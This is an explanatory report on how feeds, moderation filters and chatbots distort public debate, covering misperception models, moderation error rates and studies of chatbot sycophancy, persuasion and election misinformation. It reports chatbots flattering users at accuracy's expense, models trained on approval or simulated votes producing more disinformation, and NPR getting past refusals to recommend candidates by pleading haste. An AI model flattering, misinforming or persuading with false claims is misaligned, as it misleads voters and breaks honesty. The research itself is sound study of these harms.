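For two groups of 50, with 5 internal ties per person in the first and 10 in the second, and p at 0.01, the formula gives −250/850, or −0.29. A simulation by Palermo and colleagues gave −0.26. People would therefore think the second group makes up about 63% of the population, when it is exactly half. Its members' views reach more people because they have more ties.

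More contact between the groups helps in this case. If p rises to 0.1, the second group appears to make up 57%. But contact across party lines can also create an error. Suppose one group has 80 members and the other 20, with 10 internal ties per person in both. The majority appears to make up 78% of the population when p is 0.01, but only 68% when p is 0.1. This happens because members of the smaller group have more outside ties each, so they get more than their share of attention.

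Palermo and colleagues checked the model against small surveys in Germany, the United States and South Korea, which asked people about their own habits and beliefs and those of their acquaintances and country. The model scored 4.0 on an error measure where 1 would be a good fit. A simpler prediction, that people generalise from their acquaintances, scored 4.8. The network evidently explains part of the misperception, but other biases matter too.

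### Whether correcting the picture helps

Telling people how few users post harmful content can correct some of their misjudgments about each other. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 611 people either to learn this fact or to read about Reddit's history. Those who learned it felt better, saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens, and had a more accurate idea of how many others want less harmful content. But they were no less cynical about people and no more trusting than the other group.

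Partisan hostility is harder still to change. When Dias and colleagues combined 12 studies of corrections, they found only weak effects. In their own experiments, people who learned the truth about their opponents' support for undemocratic practices updated that belief, but their own support for such practices stayed the same. The researchers also showed some people false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had assumed. These people believed the statistics but grew no more hostile. This is evidence against the theory that misperceptions drive hostility, because worse misperceptions should then have increased it. Other experiments have been more encouraging. In a test of 25 short treatments, corrections were among those that reduced support for undemocratic practices, though no treatment reduced it by more than 5.8 percentage points.

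Some people don't believe the correction. Commenting on data about the other party, a Democrat told More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, "I just can't believe they really answered like that."

When treatments do reduce hostility, the effect fades. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies. The treatments ranged from corrections to conversations with opponents, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). On average they improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the gain disappeared within two weeks. Sean Westwood, who worked on this analysis and the one by Dias and colleagues, blames political and media systems that keep rewarding outrage.

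These experiments all measured beliefs, feelings and attitudes. They don't show whether a supporter of the flood wall becomes more willing to speak at the meeting when she learns that she is in the majority. She might, even if she doesn't like her opponents any better.

If a single correction fades because the feed keeps repeating the distortion, changing the feed itself should have a longer-lasting effect. *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* describes experiments in which Van Bavel and his colleagues paid X users a small amount to unfollow the most divisive political accounts. A month later, the users' animosity towards other political groups had fallen by 23%, and nearly half chose not to follow the accounts again. Those who kept their new feeds still reported less animosity 11 months after the study, though some of this lasting difference may reflect the kind of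 person who chooses to keep such a feed.

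## Errors in automated content moderation

Platforms also remove some posts altogether. Few people object to removing threats, frauds or calls to violence, so moderation is the main example of a defensible goal that software carries out badly. A filter can mistakenly remove a permitted post (a false positive) or leave up one that breaks the rules (a false negative).

### From a post to a removal

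A moderation filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Engineers train it on posts that human reviewers have already judged, so that it learns to predict their judgements. It gives each new post a score from 0 to 1, estimating how likely a reviewer is to find a violation. The company then chooses thresholds. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone.

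No score threshold removes every violation and nothing else, because some permitted posts score higher than some violations. "Let's drown the council in letters" shares most of its words with a threat and may score higher than a real threat written in slang. Lowering the threshold removes more violations but also more permitted posts.

Suppose 1% of a million posts break the rules. With a low threshold for flagging posts, a moderation filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With a high threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

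| | Low threshold | High threshold | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 9,500 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Wrongful removals | 49,500 | 990 | 0 |
| Violations left up | 500 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of removals that are right | 16% | 86% | – |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 95% | 99.5% | 99% |

At the low threshold, the filter wrongly removes 5% of the 990,000 permitted posts, or 49,500, so only 16% of its 59,000 removals are right. Engineers call this share precision. Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches. Overall accuracy, in the last row, is a poor guide when violations are rare, because a filter that removes nothing is right 99% of the time, more often than the filter with the low threshold.

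Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 3,500 more violations but also deletes 48,510 more permitted posts, or about 14 for each extra violation caught. This is worthwhile only if one violation does more harm than 14 wrongful deletions, which may be true of calls to burn down a house but is unlikely for rude jokes. Whether the low threshold is worthwhile also depends on how common violations are. If 20% of posts broke the rules, as they might on a local forum during a riot, 83% of the low-threshold filter's removals would be correct.

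### YouTube's choice in 2020

Human reviewers can catch many false positives before anyone loses a post. Each quarter, YouTube's reviewers normally clear millions of videos that its software has flagged, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept most reviewers from working, YouTube chose to let the software remove more videos unchecked rather than flag fewer, and said it was accepting lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety.

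Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, more than double the previous quarter's total. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

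None of these figures is an error rate. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed, which is roughly a lower bound on the error rate because owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The 50% success rate of appeals probably far overstates the error rate for all removals, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube limited the damage by mostly not issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no human had reviewed. It later brought back human moderators, as YouGov notes.

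### Who bears the errors

A classifier trained on human judgements also learns the reviewers' mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators in several widely used datasets tended to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to rate the tweets offensive when told which dialect they were probably reading. A company that checks its filter against the same kind of reviewers would miss the problem, because the reviewers would agree with the filter's mistakes.

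In languages other than English, moderation has usually failed by leaving dangerous posts up. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015, when hatred of the Rohingya minority was already spreading in Myanmar. Its translation software turned a Burmese post that urged people to kill Rohingya into an English sentence about a rainbow. Later in 2018, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021 showed that the company had lacked hate-speech classifiers for Amharic and Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages.

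Facebook's screening of political ads missed many of them and wrongly flagged ads that were not political. Advertisers have to declare political ads, and Facebook tries to detect the undeclared ones. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million ads, 4.2 million of them political. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more ads than it detected, and 55% of those it detected in the United States were not political, according to Michigan Public (2021). Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's ad for new models.

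Errors in automated moderation can keep civic groups from reaching people just before a vote. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook in the weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Facebook blocked some ads for Veterans Day events and national parks, even though its rules allowed them. The same audit found no sign that Google was enforcing its political ad policy, which could mean that Google was more accurate or that it was hardly checking.

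### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In late 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high", according to Northeastern University. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of posts a day, one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

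In January 2025 Meta stopped scanning automatically for most less serious violations and began waiting for users to report them. It kept automated scanning for illegal and severe content such as terrorism and fraud. It also replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), wrongful removals in the United States fell by more than 75% on a weekly basis. But a company can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, without judging posts any more accurately. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and action against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

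Precision is the better measure, and it seems to have improved more modestly, from between 80% and 90% in December 2024 to about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The 2024 and 2026 estimates may not cover exactly the same removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

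According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was a mistake, and fewer than one in a thousand of all posts were wrongly removed. The second rate is much lower because most posts are never removed, but users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so it could still mean a great many wrongful deletions.

A single average is also a poor measure of accuracy on political speech. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam, over a hundred times its removals for hateful conduct. If the average includes spam, precision would fall by at most about one percentage point even if every hateful-conduct removal were wrong.

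The new policy's effect on harmful content is harder to measure. Meta tracks prevalence, an estimate of how often users see violating content, and reports that it has stayed steady for most kinds. Violent and graphic content is an exception. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that it rose from 0.06% to 0.07% of what people saw on Facebook at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 0.20% to 0.21%. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, and the latest one to real-world events. It has also changed its detection tools and begun using AI to measure prevalence, so the threefold increase doesn't reliably measure the policy's effect.

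The official trend may be even less informative for hate speech. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, points out that Meta changed how it assesses hate speech violations as well as how it enforces the rules. If a rule no longer covers an insult, the insult can spread without raising the reported prevalence.

### What the European figures add

The European Union now requires large platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first standardised reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows five platforms' self-reported figures.

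| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures resemble those for the high threshold in the worked example, with few wrongful removals but almost half the violations missed. Users' reports may later bring some of the missed violations to a reviewer. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but a recall near zero, similar to the results of a filter that removes nothing. This recall is so low that YouTube may have counted something different from the other platforms.

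Outsiders can't check the better-looking results either. X labelled nearly all its individual moderation decisions as made without automation, although it made many of them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled none of their individual decisions as fully automated.

Appeals offer a check on automated filters. In two years, users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. That figure may overstate how often platforms err, because one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, often rules for the user by default when a platform fails to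 send the disputed content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Still, it has judged more than 1,700 platform decisions to be wrong, including decisions to remove posts that should have stayed up and decisions to keep posts that should have been removed, according to Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026).

### Language models as moderators

By June 2026, large language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from human reviewers, and Meta aimed for at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

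A better model can reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals because it gives violating and permitted posts more distinct scores, while changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in tests on sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. That could close the kind of gap that left Burmese and Amharic speakers exposed.

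Covering a language is easier than moderating it well, though. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that some human teams have shrunk by half (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Their account and Meta's average could both be right. For example, if human reviewers make 90 mistakes in English and 10 in smaller languages, and the models make 67 and 20, total errors fall by 13% even though errors in the smaller languages double.

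Meta says people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI.

### What the errors do to deliberation

Wrongful removals do more harm to a public debate when they fall mostly on one side. Suppose a town's residents write 60 posts in favour of a flood wall and 40 against. If a filter deletes 5% from each side, 57 and 38 remain, and supporters' share is still 60%. But if the supporters mostly live by the river and write in a dialect that the filter misreads, it might delete 40% of their posts and still only 5% of their opponents'. Readers then see 36 posts in favour and 38 against, and the town loses some of what the river residents know about past floods. A count of errors therefore understates the harm from the uneven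 errors on African American English, and from Meta's mistakes, which heavily censored LGBTQ+ content according to reports cited by the EFF.

Threats and incitement can silence people just as deleting their posts can. A woman who is threatened, for example, may stay away from a public meeting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that slurs against gay men rose by 58% and slurs against transgender people by 62% after Elon Musk cut X's safety teams (APC, *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, 2026). X also restored many suspended accounts around that time, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole rise. Counts of slurs also don't show how many people stopped speaking.

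Platforms have to remove some content, given that Meta acted on a billion fake accounts in a single quarter, so they must choose a removal threshold for each kind of post. A low threshold makes sense for incitement where violence is likely, since a missed post may lead to deaths and a wrongly deleted one can be restored. A higher threshold is usually better for ordinary political argument. Meta's retreat from scanning for minor violations is defensible on those grounds, even if the company has not shown how much it harmed the people targeted by the posts it left up.

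The harm from a mistaken suspension also depends on its timing, because restoring the account cannot recover the time lost. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, which are to be expected from a protest movement on its busiest day. The next day it gave a different explanation, involving an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts.

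Errors like this also weaken trust in the platform's impartiality. In Brazil's presidential campaign the same month, Meta's software translated a comment calling Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" as "future president". His opponent, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the electoral court about the mistranslation and about restrictions on his accounts. Meta blamed technical errors, but prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign then said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. When the company does not show how its systems make decisions, voters cannot tell technical errors from bias, and each side can believe that the platform is working against it.

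FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that people who think a platform censors their side will leave for one where nearly everyone agrees with them, and grow more extreme there. It is plausible that they would leave, but the Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded posts found no change in polarisation, which is a reason to doubt that they would grow more extreme. Meta has offered a practical remedy, at least for campaigns. In its filing to the Brazilian court, it promised human review within two hours whenever its software restricts a presidential candidate's advertising account.

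## Chatbots that mislead, flatter or over-persuade

Unlike feeds and filters, which choose among things people have written, a chatbot writes the answer itself. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of these users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). A voter who asks how to register, or whether a flood wall is worth its cost, gets one fluent reply instead of a list of competing sources, so she may see no reason to look further even if the reply is wrong.

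### Training on human approval

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. They first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The result can continue any text, including bad advice, so they then train it to give answers that people approve of. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r:

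P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for answer A predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

People want answers that are correct and useful, and their approval is a proxy for those qualities. The proxy works tolerably for a recipe or a polite letter, which readers can judge for themselves. It works less well for a flood forecast, because people who ask for one usually don't know the answer.

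Suppose people compare a correct answer that contradicts the questioner with a wrong answer that agrees with her. When they can check the facts, they always pick the correct answer. When they can't, they pick the agreeable one 70% of the time. If they can check the facts in a quarter of cases, the correct answer wins 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 47.5% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices then scores the agreeable answer slightly higher, and a chatbot that maximises the score may give that answer nearly every time. In this example, the correct answer wins most comparisons only if people can check the facts in more than about 29% of cases.

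People seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that participants rated agreeable answers to personal dilemmas about 9% higher in quality than critical ones. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracks ratings or repeat visits therefore gets data that favours flattery.

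Many wrong answers are unrelated to this proxy. A chatbot that gives an outdated registration deadline has the right objective but fails at the task, as does a moderation filter that deletes a lawful post.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters type, and covered 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Mistakes in 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

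Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

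Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said its internal comparison of that interface with the ordinary website had found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

When asked voting questions in Spanish, the tools refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

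Refusals also make error rates hard to compare, because a chatbot can lower its error rate by answering less often, just as a platform can reduce wrongful removals by removing less. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% named no congressional district, only 41% named the right one, and about 11% named the wrong one, pointing the voter to the wrong House race. The error rate among guides that named a district was 22%. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but mainly because they usually left the district out.

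Some of the mistakes came from other AI systems. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, repeating an error from a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page.

These tests count wrong answers but don't measure how many people lose their vote because of them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates from a one-week sample that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concern elections or voting. That share is small, but a voter who is given a wrong deadline can lose her chance to vote in that election, and the same model may give other users the same wrong deadline.

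### Wrong answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested chatbots on news in general. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They examined more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

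The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered equally often.

The 20% figure is the best guide to how often a reader would be misinformed. Bad sourcing does a different kind of harm, because attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it can lower trust in that broadcaster. The judges worked for organisations with a stake in how chatbots treat their reporting, and they applied a professional standard that many human summaries would also fail.

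The share of answers with significant problems on BBC-related questions had already fallen from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later test, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the 2025 percentages describe today's chatbots poorly. But chatbots still made errors in the 2026 voting tests, even on questions with one official answer.

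### Chatbots that agree too much

Some chatbots give users what they want after a little pressure. NPR tested five of them by posing as three kinds of New York voter, and all five declined to recommend candidates at first. NPR got past most of these refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. Bot Mutiny recounts that after two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who suited their views. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought that response and did not reflect typical use. In Anthropic's sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations.

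A list that matches a voter's stated views may help her. Sycophancy is more worrying because the chatbot agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers use the word for several behaviours, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's actions and supporting the user's existing political views (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026).

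Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the final version of their work, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose author had lost the vote, and the models still took the author's side in 51% of them. Selecting the posts this way sets the human rate at zero, which makes the contrast somewhat stark by design.

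They then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. Participants either imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a single reply, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Half of them, chosen at random, got agreeable replies, and the rest got critical or less supportive ones. The table shows the difference agreeable replies made, in points on a seven-point scale.

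| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source of reply varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The most realistic experiment produced the smallest effects, with feeling right up 25% and willingness to apologise or make amends down 10%. Those are still large changes for one conversation. In the second experiment, telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than another person made no significant difference, so labelling a chatbot as a machine probably won't protect its users.

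Every participant got some kind of advice, so the experiments can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. They also measured intentions shortly after the conversation, and personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a flatmate, differ from political ones, such as a dispute over taxes. But after a town votes on a flood wall, the winners and losers need to work together, which is harder if both have grown surer that the other side was at fault.

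In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied chatbot conversations about political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation about gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the user's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care. The third also used Claude and Gemini.

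Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that people who talked to agreeable chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views. In the third experiment, some chatbots offered one-sided facts and others only validation. The facts did most to make views more extreme, although people's enjoyment of the conversation came mainly from the validation. Removing the compliments would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but do little to reduce polarisation. Participants also tended to regard the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that questioned them as highly biased.

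A single chatbot that reinforces every user's existing views can push people apart. Suppose the shopkeeper by the river rates her support for the wall at 60 out of 100 and the taxpayer on the hill rates his at 40. Both consult the same chatbot, and it moves each of them 5 points further in the direction they already lean. Their ratings are now 65 and 35, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 30.

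Even people who reason carefully can be misled by a sycophantic chatbot. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a modelling study in which an "ideal Bayesian", an imaginary person who updates her beliefs perfectly whenever she gets new evidence, could still spiral into false certainty. For example, suppose she is 60% sure of a hunch and wrongly thinks the chatbot agrees with 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. Each time it agrees, she raises her odds of being right fourfold, so she is 86% sure after one reply and 99% sure after three. In fact the chatbot agrees with everything, so its replies contain no information and she should still be 60% sure.

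Real people might grow suspicious sooner, though the participants who thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased give some reason to doubt this. Real people might also ask somebody else, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* suggests that those who get used to an agreeable chatbot may find it more of an effort to talk to others, who are less likely to flatter them.

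### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Flattery moves people further in the direction they already lean, whereas a persuasive chatbot can move them wherever its operator wants. A campaign that uses one for propaganda is misusing it, but making chatbots more persuasive can also unintentionally make them say more false things.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements on one of 707 political issues. The model then tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen, and they rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their pay, but they stayed for an average of seven turns, or about nine minutes.

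A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers then looked for what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in its initial training | +1.59 |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | +2.32 |
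| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Information about the user | +0.43 |

The reward model works like the one used in approval training, but it predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. Post-training, which follows a model's initial training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The average gain from the reward model was smaller, about 32% for open models and 6% for commercial ones, which their developers had already trained extensively.

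Telling the models to offer facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less effective. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Tailoring added less than half a point, although fears about political chatbots often centre on messages tailored to each voter's psychology.

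A fact-checking model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model lowered accuracy in open models by about 2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

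False claims seem to be a by-product of this kind of persuasion rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. Training an open model to imitate successful conversations made its claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without changing its persuasiveness.

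The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining every method would shift opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is almost seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

These participants had signed up for a paid survey, whereas a voter at home can close the window or hear the other side's reply an hour later. A shift in agreement also doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. These objections apply less to the finding about accuracy, which concerns what the models said rather than how people responded.

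### Training models to win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning simulated elections, which Hackenburg's experiments did not do. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each write campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, read two statements about the same candidate, commented on both and chose one.

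El and Zou trained the models on the results in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the statement that most voters chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and the losing statement is thrown away. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict each voter's comments, which can show what made a statement appealing. One formula covers both methods. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

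L = −log π(m* | a) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a text, a is the biography, m₁ and m₂ are the two statements, m* is the winner and tᵢ is the comment by voter i. Setting λ to 0 gives rejection fine-tuning, and El and Zou set it to 1 for text feedback. The formula contains no term for truth, so the model learns to be truthful only as far as the voters reward truthfulness.

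They then used GPT-4o to check statements about 1,024 candidates who had not appeared in training. Each check, or "probe", compared a statement with the candidate's biography to detect disinformation or populist rhetoric. Human evaluators assessed the probes' accuracy.

| Model | Win rate against untrained version | Disinformation | Populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
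| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

Disinformation rose by 22% to 27% in all four cases, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Some statements also became more hostile. One untrained model called its candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions warned of an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left".

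Disinformation rose by about one and a half statements in a hundred. If each candidate had one statement, Llama's count rose from about 52 to 66. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The four cases together are more convincing than any one alone, but they are not four independent tests because the two methods share a baseline. El and Zou averaged three runs of each probe and found little variation. That shows GPT-4o graded consistently, but not how much retraining the models would change the results.

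The same training gave less consistent results when the models wrote social media posts about news stories. Under text feedback, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though the audience liked the trained model's posts better. Competition for approval therefore does not always make a model less truthful, and nobody has explained why disinformation rose in Qwen's posts but fell in Llama's.

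The simulated voters are another weakness, since language models playing people can respond to small changes in their personas in ways that people don't. El and Zou repeated the experiments with demographic profiles instead of personas. They also tested the sales task on humans, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56% of the time, but they did not run a similar test with human voters.

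### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can use facts to correct false beliefs as well as to win support for a campaign. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found none that were false and one that was misleading.

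This record is much better than that of the models told to argue for assigned political positions, perhaps because the tasks differ. A chatbot disputing the claim that the moon landing was faked has plenty of true evidence, but one told to defend any of 707 positions will sometimes have a weak case.

Chatbots can also moderate political views. Hedrih reports that in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot that questioned their beliefs became less extreme and less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in the average condition, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points towards it. Partisans will evidently listen to an opposing case from a machine, which is encouraging in a society where people seldom hear one from each other. But becoming less certain is an improvement only if the person was too certain to begin with, and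 a chatbot that questions everything would also weaken well-founded beliefs.

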